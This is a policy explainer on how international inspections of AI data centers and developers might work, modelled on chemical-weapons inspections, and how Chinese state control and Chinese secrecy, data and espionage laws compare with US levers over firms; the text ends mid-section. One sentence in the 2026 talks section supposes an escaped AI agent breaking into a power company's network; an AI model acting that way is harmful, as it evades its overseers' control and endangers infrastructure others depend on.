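# Would Chinese state-linked AI firms accept inspection differently from US firms?

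## What an inspection of an AI company would involve, and who would have to agree

In an international inspection, officials who do not answer to the host government visit a country to check whether it is complying with a treaty. Such inspectors already visit nuclear plants and chemical factories, but no treaty provides for inspections of AI companies. If governments ever agreed to limit the most powerful AI systems, each would want a way to tell whether the others were complying. The United States and China matter most here because their companies build most of the leading models.

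Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months in a data center, a warehouse-like building with large power and cooling systems. A foreign government can learn much about such a building from outside, using the satellites, sensors and other intelligence that arms-control specialists call national technical means. A satellite photograph shows the size of the cooling plant, for example, but a visit might reveal what the photograph can't, such as which model the chips are training and for whom.

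The companies that would be inspected differ considerably between the two countries. In the United States, private firms own or rent most of the relevant machines. In China, the candidates include Alibaba, Huawei, Baidu and DeepSeek. The state is not the majority owner of any of these four, but it can direct them all, to varying degrees, through party, licensing or procurement channels. The candidates also include China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, three state-owned operators that run their own data centers. Whether these differences would change an inspection depends on what it involves, and the best worked example comes from the chemical industry.

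### How inspectors visit a private chemical plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. Many of their ingredients have ordinary commercial uses, so the treaty also lets the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspect civilian plants. The United States and China are both parties to the treaty, and China has received OPCW inspectors at civilian plants for years. A routine inspection is not an accusation, because the OPCW picks the plants from a list.

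The host government draws up that list. Under the treaty's Verification Annex, which forms part of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, each state collects figures from its companies and declares every plant site above certain thresholds, with its owner or operator, its address and its main activities. The rest depends on the chemical. For Schedule 2, toxic chemicals and precursors with limited commercial use, the state must give each plant's production capacity and the total amounts the site made, processed, consumed, imported and exported. For Schedule 3, chemicals that industry uses in bulk, a range such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes is enough. A further category, "other chemical production facilities", takes in plants that make unlisted organic chemicals with equipment that could also make something worse. (Schedule 1, for chemicals with almost no use outside weapons, has a stricter regime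 of its own.)

| | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Other chemical production facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites open to inspection | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | Above 200 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes a year |
| How the OPCW picks a site | By risk, at a time the site cannot predict | Weighted random draw | Weighted random draw |
| Minimum notice before arrival at the site | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
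| Time limit, unless both sides agree to extend | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Access to records | Required, "as appropriate" | Where inspectors and host state agree it would help | Where inspectors and host state agree it would help |

No site in these categories receives more than two routine inspections a year. For Schedule 3 and other plants combined, a country's yearly total cannot exceed three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such sites can therefore receive at most eight inspections a year, and a country with 340 or more, even several thousand, can receive at most 20.

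The OPCW sends its notice to the government, and the company hears from its own national authority, the office that submits declarations and escorts inspectors. In Britain, that office telephones the company as soon as the notice arrives, according to *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a UK government guide for firms that may receive a visit. The office then assembles an escort team, usually two officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down. According to Singapore Customs' *Notification Period*, officials in Singapore visit the plant beforehand to help it prepare. India's National Authority CWC lists protecting the facility's confidential information among its escorts' duties. A company's own government is therefore present when it meets the inspectors, partly to help the company and partly to supervise it.

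According to the British guide, two to four inspectors arrive, each of whom the host government has accepted. The company briefs them for up to three hours and may give them a tour. They walk through the plants, control rooms, laboratories and warehouses, and question the managers who run them. Then they check the company's records. For scheduled chemicals, the main check is a mass balance, in which the inspectors add up what came in and what the plant made, used, sold and threw away, and see whether the totals agree. Occasionally they also ask for samples, which site staff take while the inspectors watch.

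Throughout the inspection, the company may protect its secrets through managed access, the rules that let a host hide sensitive items as long as inspectors can still judge compliance. Staff can cover equipment, log off unrelated computers, or limit how many inspectors enter a sensitive area. They can also let inspectors choose one building or filing cabinet, and staff can then redact unrelated secrets from the documents. The UK government advises firms to use these measures sparingly, since routine use makes inspectors suspicious and leads to more requests.

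The inspectors produce preliminary findings within 24 hours of finishing, and the company and its escorts can correct them. Officials check that the inspectors have wiped their hard drives and are not taking any documents without the company's consent. A final report usually follows within two weeks. Most discrepancies are clerical, such as a wrong address or an outdated owner. The serious one is an "uncertainty", which inspectors report when missing records or denied access prevent them from confirming that the site is compliant. Other member states then have reason to doubt the country as well as the company, and in Britain the company can be prosecuted.

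The treaty also lets a state demand a challenge inspection if it suspects another state of a violation. The accused government learns the location as little as 12 hours before the team reaches its point of entry, and the site does not have to be on any list. No state has yet requested one, according to the UK government.

### The same steps at a data center and a developer's offices

No government has agreed to an AI version of these rules, so the details are speculative. Most of the procedure for chemical inspections carries over fairly easily, up until the inspectors open the records.

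Declaration would work much as it does now. A government would list each data center above some threshold of chips or electrical power, with its owner, its address, and the number and type of chips inside. But the company that owns the data center often does not train the models. When a developer rents machines from a cloud provider, the provider can count the chips but the developer holds the training records, so a treaty would have to cover both companies. In China, these could be a state-owned operator and a privately owned developer at different sites.

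There are far fewer large AI data centers than chemical plants. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's formula for Schedule 3 and other plants, a country with 40 declared sites would receive at most five inspections a year, so negotiators would probably want a different formula.

Inspectors at the data center would start by counting the chips and matching their serial numbers against purchase and shipping records. They would look at the power meters and at the cabling, which helps to show whether the chips can work together on one large training run. Then they would ask for the job logs, the files in which scheduling software records who ran which job, on which chips, and for how long. With these, they could compare the chip-hours available with the chip-hours used. Ten thousand chips running for 30 days supply 7.2 million chip-hours. If the logs account for 5.5 million, and idle time and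 maintenance for another 0.5 million, the operator would have to explain the remaining 1.2 million.

The analogy weakens here because a chemical reaction leaves residues that inspectors can sample, whereas a finished computation may leave little beyond the operator's own records. Researchers have proposed that inspectors re-run part of a logged job to check whether the log is accurate, but no treaty has used this method. Advance notice would do little harm to the chip count, since nobody could quietly remove ten thousand installed chips in 48 hours. But an operator can delete a log in seconds, so even the shortest notice in the table above would be long enough to spoil the records check unless the rules required companies to preserve logs all year round.

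Inspecting the developer's offices would be more delicate. Inspectors would want training records showing how much computing a model used, what data went into it, which versions the company saved during training, and what its safety tests found. They would also want to interview the engineers who launched the runs separately from the managers who signed the declaration. A chemical plant can often put a cover over its trade secrets because the inspection doesn't depend on them, but the document that proves an AI company's compliance may also describe the method competitors would most like to copy. Someone could also carry the finished model out on a drive. One workable form of managed access might be for the company's staff to run the searches while inspectors watch the screen and leave with only totals. OPCW inspectors already work somewhat like this, in that they never operate a plant's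 equipment themselves.

### What it means to "accept" an inspection

People who ask whether a company would accept inspection may have any of three events in mind, with different actors and different dates.

State consent is a government's decision to let foreign or international inspectors into its territory, and companies have no vote in it. A government consents to inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) by joining it. After that, it cannot refuse an inspection, as the UK government tells its firms, but it can still make smaller choices, such as which inspectors to approve and where they enter the country.

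Once its government has agreed to inspection, a company can still vary in how fully it opens its sites, records and staff to inspectors. For example, it can open every site on time but send an engineer who can't answer the inspectors' questions.

Lobbying comes first, while the government is still deciding. It may be public, in speeches and testimony, or private, in ministry meetings that leave no public record.

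Suppose a multilateral treaty required inspections of every data center with more than 10,000 advanced chips. A US developer campaigns for the treaty for two years, but the Senate declines to approve it. No inspector ever arrives, so nobody learns how the developer would have treated one. A Chinese cloud company argues against the same treaty in private, but Beijing joins anyway. The company complies only in part, showing inspectors every chip but explaining that its software overwrote the job logs after 30 days. The story would be just as plausible with the countries reversed.

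The distinction determines how much each piece of evidence can prove. A chief executive's speech in favour of oversight is evidence of how the company lobbies, but only weak evidence that it would cooperate with inspectors. China's record with the OPCW helps in judging whether the state would consent to inspection, and is less useful for predicting how a cloud company would respond to a request for its logs.

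### The US-China talks of 2026

The United States and China have no agreement on inspecting AI facilities, and none of the results they announced in 2026 includes a right to visit a site. They did talk about AI more than before. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

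China and the US held their first formal AI dialogue as part of their trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the Washington summit a few days later, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. They also agreed to continue the dialogue, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and expected to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's foreign ministry said the dialogue's purpose was to "exchange views on risks and benefits", as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

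An incident channel lets one government tell the other that, for example, an escaped AI agent rather than a military unit has broken into a power company's network. It differs greatly from an inspection because the sender chooses what to disclose, whereas inspectors look for what the host might prefer to leave out.

The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November added an understanding about weapons. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The evidence for it is thin. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's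 term for AI). The Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Counting chips would not verify it, because the promise concerns who gives an order in a command post.

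The two governments also disagree about who should make the rules, which would affect who could send inspectors. Two days after the Washington summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). That position does not commit China to accepting inspections. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The same day he told Fox News that he and Xi both want reasonable safety rules and would work on them together, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told AFP before the meeting that an arms control treaty for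 AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and nothing that came out of Shenzhen gives a reason to doubt that.

By early December the most concrete move towards outside checking was a domestic American one. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* reported that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed a voluntary accord with the White House, agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models. Each company hires its own auditor, and the reported terms give foreign inspectors no role. Britain, which takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies that month, hopes to conclude an international AI safety "pact" at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico, reported that few people know what form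 the pact would take and that both Washington and Beijing would have to approve it.

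## How much control the Chinese state has over each firm, compared with US firms

If China and the US signed an inspection treaty, each government would have to get its companies to open their buildings and files. Either could pass a law that binds every company. A government that owns a company, picks its managers or controls its licences can also tell it directly what to do, which is quicker and leaves less of a record. It could use the same powers to obstruct inspectors, for instance by privately telling a company to be slow in finding its job logs. The Chinese state has far more of this power over some companies than over others.

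### The state-owned operators

China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom are the simplest case. The central government owns each of them through a parent group, which sells some shares in its subsidiaries to the public. These sales do little to reduce the government's control. According to the ownership chart in China Unicom's *Annual Report 2025*, public shareholders hold 20.1 per cent of the Hong Kong-listed company, and companies under the state-owned parent hold the other 79.9 per cent.

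The state also chooses the people who run these companies. At state-owned enterprises, the selection of senior managers goes through the Communist Party's Central Organization Department, according to *Why is Huawei So Strange?*, Hawes's book chapter on Chinese company law. In August 2015, the party swapped the chairmen of China Unicom and China Telecom. An executive whose next job depends on the party has good reason to follow its instructions to help or stall inspectors.

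This control would also make it harder for Beijing to avoid blame. If job logs were missing at a state-owned operator, other governments would probably assume that Beijing had wanted them missing. If the operator were private, Beijing could more plausibly say that the managers had been careless.

### Huawei

Huawei, which makes telecom equipment and AI chips, is not publicly traded. Its *Corporate Fact Sheet* describes it as a private company wholly owned by 169,054 employees and retired beneficiaries, with the founder, Ren Zhengfei, holding about 0.59 per cent at the end of 2025. But its formal register lists only Ren and a trade union as shareholders, and scholars disagree about what the union's stake of roughly 99 per cent means.

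Huawei employees hold "restricted phantom shares", which they buy in return for a share of the profits. They can't sell the shares to anyone else, and the company buys them back when they leave. According to Huawei's *Shareholders & Representatives*, employees elect a commission of up to 115 representatives, with one vote per share, and the commission elects the board of directors, which it last did in 2023.

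*Who Owns Huawei?* (Balding and Clarke, 2019) argues that this is at most a profit-sharing contract. It points out that members of a Chinese trade union have no right to the union's assets, and that Chinese unions are public bodies. If the union's stake is genuine and the union works as Chinese unions generally do, Huawei may be "effectively state-owned".

Hawes thinks the union is a shareholder in name only. In 1997, the city of Shenzhen told companies with employee shares to register them under the union, because the union was a legal person and the committee that looked after the shares was not. The rules gave the union no decision-making power. The arrangement also gets around a Chinese law that limits this type of company to 50 shareholders. Balding, in a reply to another critic published in Pekingnology's *Prof. Balding has (apparently) responded to this newsletter on Huawei*, objected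 that such arguments accept what the legal records say and then claim that reality is different.

Hawes's explanation of the union is better, because Balding and Clarke's case for state ownership depends on two unproven assumptions and Hawes found no credible evidence that outsiders choose Huawei's board or senior managers. But Balding and Clarke are right that ordinary employees don't control the company. Senior managers hold more of the shares, and Ren can veto major decisions.

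How the state could get an instruction to Huawei's managers matters more for an inspection. One possible route is the company's Communist Party branch. Chinese company law and the party's charter require any private business to set up a branch if three or more party members who work there ask for one. Huawei has had a branch since 1995, and by 2007 it had about 12,000 members, around 14 per cent of the workforce. A US congressional committee worried in 2012 that the branch could carry government orders into the company. Huawei says the branch has no part in business decisions. Hawes, drawing on interviews that party officials at the company gave to Chinese media, finds that the branch works almost entirely on employees' ethics and morale. In his view, Huawei's management has in effect co-opted it.

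A party committee of this kind could pass on an instruction to admit or obstruct inspectors, but it has no obvious way to force managers to comply. It might not need to if its own secretary is in charge of the inspection. When Hawes was writing, Huawei's party secretary was also its chief ethics and compliance officer, and a company could well give that officer the job.

The state is also an important customer. Hawes reports that since the early 1990s, Huawei has sold the vast majority of its equipment to state-owned telecom firms in China and to telecom companies abroad. Officials could tell the Chinese operators to buy elsewhere if Huawei turned inspectors away, or if it let them in against Beijing's wishes. That threat would take months to have any effect, so it would influence Huawei's general attitude toward inspection more than its decision to admit inspectors on a given day.

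### Alibaba and Baidu

Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business and develops the Qwen models, has a formal corporate structure much like an American company's. Its parent is registered in the Cayman Islands and listed in New York and Hong Kong. Its annual report for the year to March 2026 lists no shareholder with 5 per cent or more, and its directors and executives together own 1.9 per cent (Alibaba, 2026). Shareholders of record with US addresses hold about 22 per cent.

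China restricts foreign investment in parts of the internet industry, so Alibaba's parent company, which is registered in the Cayman Islands, can't hold some of the licences it needs. Chinese firms owned by Chinese citizens hold them instead, and Alibaba controls these firms, known as variable interest entities, through contracts. The arrangement depends on regulators continuing to tolerate it, which gives them considerable power over the company.

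Alibaba's account of its payments business, Alipay, shows how regulators can use a licence to influence a firm. In June 2010, China's central bank announced that payment companies would have to stop operating if they didn't have a licence by September 2011. It published guidelines for Chinese-owned applicants but none for companies with foreign investors, such as Alipay. Alibaba's managers decided not to wait for them. In 2011, without an order from the central bank, the company gave up its entire interest in Alipay, which received its licence that May. If regulators required cloud businesses to admit inspectors, or to refuse them, as a condition of operating, Alibaba would have little choice but to comply.

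A more direct method is the special management share, often called a golden share. A state-backed fund buys about 1 per cent of a company or one of its subsidiaries and receives a board seat, a veto over important decisions, or both, according to the Lebanese news site Sawt Beirut. In January 2023, a fund belonging to China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, took 1 per cent of an Alibaba subsidiary in Guangzhou. The NZ Herald, citing unnamed sources, reported that the regulator wanted tighter control over content on Alibaba's video site, Youku, and its web browser. Sayari (2026), a corporate data firm, found in company records that the subsidiary had also gained a director with the same name as a mid-level official at the regulator. A state-owned media group also took 1 per cent of Youku's film and television unit and put one of its own managers on the board.

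These shares would be of limited use in an AI inspection. Both stakes are in businesses that deal with what people watch and read, not in Alibaba's cloud division, so the state's directors would have no vote on its data centers. Beijing could buy a similar stake in the cloud division. Its director could then veto an agreement with inspectors, but couldn't use the veto to make an engineer answer their questions properly.

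Baidu, the search company behind the Ernie models, also has a Cayman parent, foreign shareholders and Chinese licence-holding companies that it controls by contract. The main difference from Alibaba is that Baidu's founder, Robin Li, holds shares with ten votes each, so outside investors would find it hard to overrule him. The state's power over both companies comes mainly from licences.

### DeepSeek

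Until 2026, DeepSeek was about as independent as a Chinese AI company could be. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, financed it from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and refused outside money for years. *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that Liang controlled nearly the entire company in May 2026 and that its first outside investment had come from the Chinese government.

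The state had a smaller role than some had expected in that funding round, which closed at more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). Liang put in around 20 billion yuan, more than anyone else, according to the South China Morning Post. Most of the other investors had to invest through a partnership he manages, with no votes and no right to withdraw for five years. The state-backed AI investment fund was the exception, investing directly and keeping its voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*.

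Two of the state-owned operators, China Mobile and China Telecom, invested in a second funding round in the autumn. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reported, citing company registration records, that the round's investors hold 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek through a shared vehicle. China Mobile contributed about 7.7 per cent of the money, equivalent to roughly 1.3 per cent of the company. The largest contributors were affiliates of the internet company Tencent and funds backed by the battery maker CATL.

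None of these stakes looks large enough to decide whether DeepSeek admits inspectors. The company's plan to go public gives officials more leverage than their shares do. DeepSeek wants to list in Shanghai early in 2027 and has hired the state-owned bank Citic Securities to advise it, according to Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO*. The listing needs approval from Chinese regulators, so DeepSeek's founder would find it hard to refuse official requests while that approval is pending.

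### Filing rules and travel limits

The Chinese state has two other powers over AI companies, regardless of who owns them. A company that offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China may have to pass a security assessment and file with regulators before launch. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express the rules also allow regulators to inspect the training data and algorithms behind the service. Chinese officials can therefore already demand some of the evidence that foreign inspectors would want to see.

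Regulators could make cooperation with inspectors a condition of filing, and could presumably delay the filing of a company that showed outsiders too much. But this power applies only to companies that serve the public, so it might not reach a data center that only rents out chips, or a model that its developer keeps for internal use. Zhao adds that releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, may not clearly count as a public service either. DeepSeek releases its weights for anyone to download, but the rules do apply to its public chatbot.

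The Chinese state's other power is over the firms' staff. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that leading AI specialists at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report, which relied on unnamed sources (*China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026).

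If the report is right, Beijing could use the travel limits to stop inspectors from interviewing an engineer abroad, where the engineer might speak more freely. The UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the option of holding interviews abroad in 2002. Inspectors could still interview the engineer in Hangzhou, but government escorts would probably be close by. Permission to travel would not help inspectors much if the engineer didn't want to talk.

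### What Washington can do

The US government owns none of the big US cloud companies, and none has a party branch inside it. Founders are often in charge, as in China. When Hawes was writing, Larry Page and Sergey Brin held 51.3 per cent of the votes at Google's parent company with 14 per cent of its equity. Washington would need a legal power, or something to offer that the company wants, to get foreign inspectors into a building against the wishes of founders with that much control.

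A government agency that buys AI services can write a right of access into the contract, and a company that signs has agreed to it. But a company can also decline the contract and lose the sale, which it can bear if most of its customers are private.

Export controls give the US government more power to keep foreign inspectors out than to make firms admit them. The Commerce Department decides who may ship advanced chips abroad and can attach conditions to a licence, but this gives it little power over a US data center that exports nothing. Under the same rules, however, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it, even inside the United States. A company could therefore truthfully tell a foreign inspector that it needed a licence to show them certain technical files, and the government could refuse to grant one.

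The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the closest US law comes to letting the government command companies. It lets the president make companies put defence orders ahead of other customers, though its main provisions lapse unless Congress keeps renewing them. Officials can also demand information and inspect records and premises when necessary to carry out the Act. In October 2023, President Joe Biden used it in an executive order requiring AI developers to report on their largest training runs and safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress designed the Act to supply the military, so using it to bring in foreign inspectors would stretch it a long way, and a company could challenge that in court.

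The US government also uses some methods that resemble China's. In 2025 the Trump administration took a golden share in US Steel, which gave the president a veto over decisions such as moving its headquarters. It also took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel. Neither company is a leading AI developer. The White House accord on outside auditors was voluntary, so informal pressure can work on American firms too. Zhao points out that a stronger proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to place independent evaluators inside AI labs is still not US regulation.

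| Firm | Owner | Government's strongest lever | Who could order access once the government consents |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom, China Mobile, China Unicom | Chinese state, with minority public shareholders | Choosing the executives | The state, as owner |
| Huawei | Current and retired employees, through a union; senior managers have most influence | Purchases by state-owned telecom firms | Regulators; party officials informally |
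| Alibaba | Dispersed shareholders, many of them foreign | Licences | Regulators |
| Baidu | Public shareholders; the founder has extra votes | Licences | Regulators |
| DeepSeek | Mainly its founder, with state and private investors | Approval of its services and its stock market listing | Regulators |
| US cloud companies and AI developers | Private shareholders, often with a founder in control | Legislation | An agency or court, under a law passed by Congress |

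### Whether Chinese companies are arms of the state

Apart from the state-owned operators, Chinese technology companies are not owned or run by the state, although some American politicians treat them all as arms of it. Huawei's directors are long-serving employees. Hawes cites a 2019 Los Angeles Times investigation in which US intelligence officials privately admitted that they had no hard evidence for the most damning claims about Chinese control of the company. Liang kept outside investors out of DeepSeek for years and then gave most of them no vote. The golden shares also suggest some independence, because a regulator that could already direct Youku at will would have had less reason to buy a seat on its board. However, the regulator may just have wanted a more convenient way to give instructions.

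Most of this evidence concerns business decisions, such as who sits on the board and who shares in the profits, which Beijing may be content to leave to the firms. Hawes himself warns that the lack of state ownership does not prove that Huawei is independent of the government. Letting foreign inspectors into an AI data center would be a matter of national security, and it is hard to imagine Alibaba or DeepSeek defying a direct order to admit or refuse them. An American company could ask a judge to block such an order and expect the court to consider the request seriously.

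Private Chinese firms' independence would matter more after inspectors arrived. Officials can order Huawei to hand over its job logs, but its engineers know far better than they do which logs exist and what is missing from them. If managers wanted to withhold something to protect a trade secret, the government might not notice.

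## What Chinese law lets a company show a foreign inspector

A Chinese company might break the law by giving foreign inspectors its job logs. Several Chinese statutes restrict what companies can tell foreigners, but most of them allow disclosure if a Chinese government body approves it. If the Chinese government agreed to inspection, it could approve disclosure for every declared site at once or leave each company to request approval. Companies would probably show inspectors much less if they had to request it themselves.

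### State secrets

A company's lawyers would start with the State Secrets Law, because breaking it can lead to prison. The law defines state secrets as "matters that have a vital bearing on national security and interests", in LexisNexis' English translation, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024). They can concern the economy, science and technology as well as defence. China's legislature revised the law in February 2024, and JETRO's Japanese translation, *中華人民共和国国家秘密保護法（仮訳）* (2026), which was updated in March 2026, lists no later revision.

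Only central, provincial and city-level government bodies, and organisations they authorise, can classify a document as a state secret. A company can't do so without that authorisation. Under the classification rules in force since May 2025, the National Administration of State Secrets Protection's *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025), trade secrets and private personal matters cannot be state secrets. In principle, then, a company can't use the secrecy law to withhold an ordinary customer list.

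In practice, an organisation unsure whether material is secret would tend to withhold it. If an organisation that handles state secrets produces something on the official lists but lacks the power to classify it, it must first protect the material and immediately ask a body that has that power. When it is unclear whether something is secret, the national or provincial secrecy administration decides. A routine chemical inspection lasts at most 96 hours, so inspectors could easily leave before a ruling came.

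Article 37 covers giving state secrets to foreign organisations, including their offices in China. It requires the Chinese side to follow "relevant state provisions", and so allows disclosure under other rules. The 2010 version required approval from a central government department or a province, and a confidentiality agreement with the recipient, as the side-by-side texts in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) show. Under Article 40, nobody may open a military zone, or any other site that is itself a state secret, to outsiders without approval from the relevant department. If a data center had one hall for secret work, its managers would need that approval before letting inspectors into the hall.

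The 2024 revision also added "work secrets" in Article 64. These are non-state-secret matters that an organisation produces or obtains in its work and that would cause some harm if leaked. The law leaves the details to separate rules. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the article mainly concerns government agencies and related bodies rather than businesses, and notes that the term already appeared in the Civil Servant Law of 2005. The legal translation firm CBL Translations says that agencies could change what counts as a work secret through later rules, which worries international businesses.

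The legal risk of showing material to a foreign inspector probably varies by company. The law firm Morrison Foerster finds in *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* that the revised law mainly affects government agencies and enterprises with access to state secrets. A state-owned operator that hosts a ministry's systems is more likely to fit that description than DeepSeek. The companies Beijing could most easily order to cooperate may therefore also have the most material they can't show without permission.

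### Data and personal information

Most of the records in an AI inspection would not be state secrets. The main restriction on sharing them is Article 36 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). It bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to "any overseas judicial or law enforcement body" without "the approval of the competent authorities". Jihong Chen, a lawyer at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, classes it as a blocking statute, a law that prevents companies from complying with foreign demands (Chen (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*). Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, requires the same approval for personal information, which in a job log might be the names of the engineers who started each job.

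Article 36 also tells Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests according to treaties China has joined, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. Han Kun, another Chinese law firm, concludes that the approval requirement applies only where there is no treaty, intergovernmental agreement or reciprocity. If so, the company might not need approval once China joins an inspection treaty. But the sentence that forbids disclosure makes no exception for treaties. A cautious company would assume that it still has to wait for the authorities' decision, even if a treaty guides that decision.

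It is unclear whether either article would apply to treaty inspectors. The legislature wrote the articles for foreign courts, police and other enforcement agencies, which can punish people. OPCW inspectors report to an international organisation, whose member states decide what to do, and do not punish anyone themselves. On a literal reading, an AI inspectorate that worked the same way would fall outside both articles.

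American officials inspecting under a treaty between the two countries would look more like law enforcement, especially if they came from the department that enforces export controls. The long dispute over US access to Chinese companies' audit papers would also make Chinese officials wary of American inspectors. In either case, few companies would rely on a literal reading of the law when they could ask a regulator first.

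The rules on "important data" apply regardless of who receives it. This is data that regulators single out because a leak could harm national security or the public interest. Article 31 of the Data Security Law requires companies to follow special procedures before sending it abroad. If managed access let inspectors leave with only totals, the company could argue that no important data had left the country, but regulators might count showing inspectors the log as an export.

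Regulators should at least know which companies hold such data. According to the National Law Review's *China Newsletter* (2026), companies that process important data have had to assess the risks at least once a year since 20 August 2026 and send regulators the report. Officials said that changes such as using new technology, including AI model training, could call for an extra assessment. "Core data", the most sensitive class, falls under separate rules that regulators have yet to specify.

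### Espionage, and the decrees of 2026

The Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, covers more than state secrets. Under Article 4, espionage can include illegally providing foreigners with other documents, data or materials that relate to national security or interests, even if the recipient is an inspector who doesn't work for an intelligence agency. Because this provision covers only illegal disclosure, an engineer who has official permission to answer an inspector's question has a good defence, but one who answers without permission, even just to be helpful, might not. The Criminal Law punishes unlawfully supplying state secrets or intelligence to foreigners with prison or, in the most serious cases, death.

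In April 2026, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued Decree No. 835, which can stop companies from cooperating with foreign governments. It covers foreign measures that violate international law and harm China's interests, according to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026). The Ministry of Justice decides which measures qualify and can issue "non-enforcement orders" against them. Violators face fines, asset freezes and bans on data transfers, according to *Caught In The Crossfire*, an analysis by the US law firm Jones Day.

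The ministry has already used the decree against two European Union investigations. In May it declared the EU's investigation of Nuctech, a maker of security scanners, unlawful. In August it did the same with an investigation into the online retailer JD.com's planned takeover of the German company Ceconomy, and announced that no organisation or individual may comply with the investigation or help carry it out, according to Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026). JD.com presumably had a commercial reason to cooperate, since it wanted to buy Ceconomy, but the ban applied to it anyway.

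The decree should not apply to an inspection under a treaty that China had joined, because such an inspection would be hard to describe as a violation of international law. A foreign law that made Chinese cloud companies admit inspectors without Beijing's agreement would be an obvious target. Even if an inspector requested the same file in both cases, the company would be free to consider the request only under the treaty.

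Article 13 of a companion decree, No. 834, covers the collection of supply-chain information, even on site. It would therefore apply to inspectors who matched chips' serial numbers against purchase records. Mondaq's *Two Regulations, One Direction* finds that Article 13 applies existing data and national security law to such work rather than adding a separate ban. Permission under those laws should therefore be enough.

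### The National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law also requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they know of that work secret.

Many American officials read this as a power to compel any Chinese company to do what intelligence officers want. On that reading, an officer could, for example, tell a cloud company to leave a job out of its logs, and the company could neither refuse nor warn the inspectors.

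Huawei has disputed that reading. In 2018 it gave the US telecom regulator a declaration from two lawyers at Zhong Lun, who argued that Chinese law does not oblige the company to plant back doors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, who co-wrote the paper on Huawei's ownership, criticised the declaration. Supporters of the narrower reading point out that Article 7 covers only lawful intelligence work, and that Article 8 requires the agencies to respect the rights of individuals and organisations. But in practice, a Chinese company would find it very hard to get a court to enforce those limits against a security agency.

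The argument has mostly been about Huawei's equipment abroad. It matters less for a data center in China, where companies must already cooperate under the Data Security Law when police or national security agencies need data for national security or a criminal investigation, though the agency must first go through "strict approval formalities". But that law does not require companies to falsify a log. Officials who wanted a false log would have to rely on the vaguer Article 7, or on the informal pressure they can put on most Chinese companies anyway.

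### How chemical inspectors get permission

China has already solved a version of this problem for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). It published regulations on monitored chemicals in 1995 and detailed rules on 10 March 1997, seven weeks before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, so Chinese companies had domestic rules to follow by the time their first international obligations began. The industry ministry later rewrote the detailed rules because the OPCW was shifting its focus from destroying weapons to checking industry, according to the ministry's explanatory note, *关于《中华人民共和国监控化学品管理条例》实施细则（修订征求意见稿）的说明* (2021).

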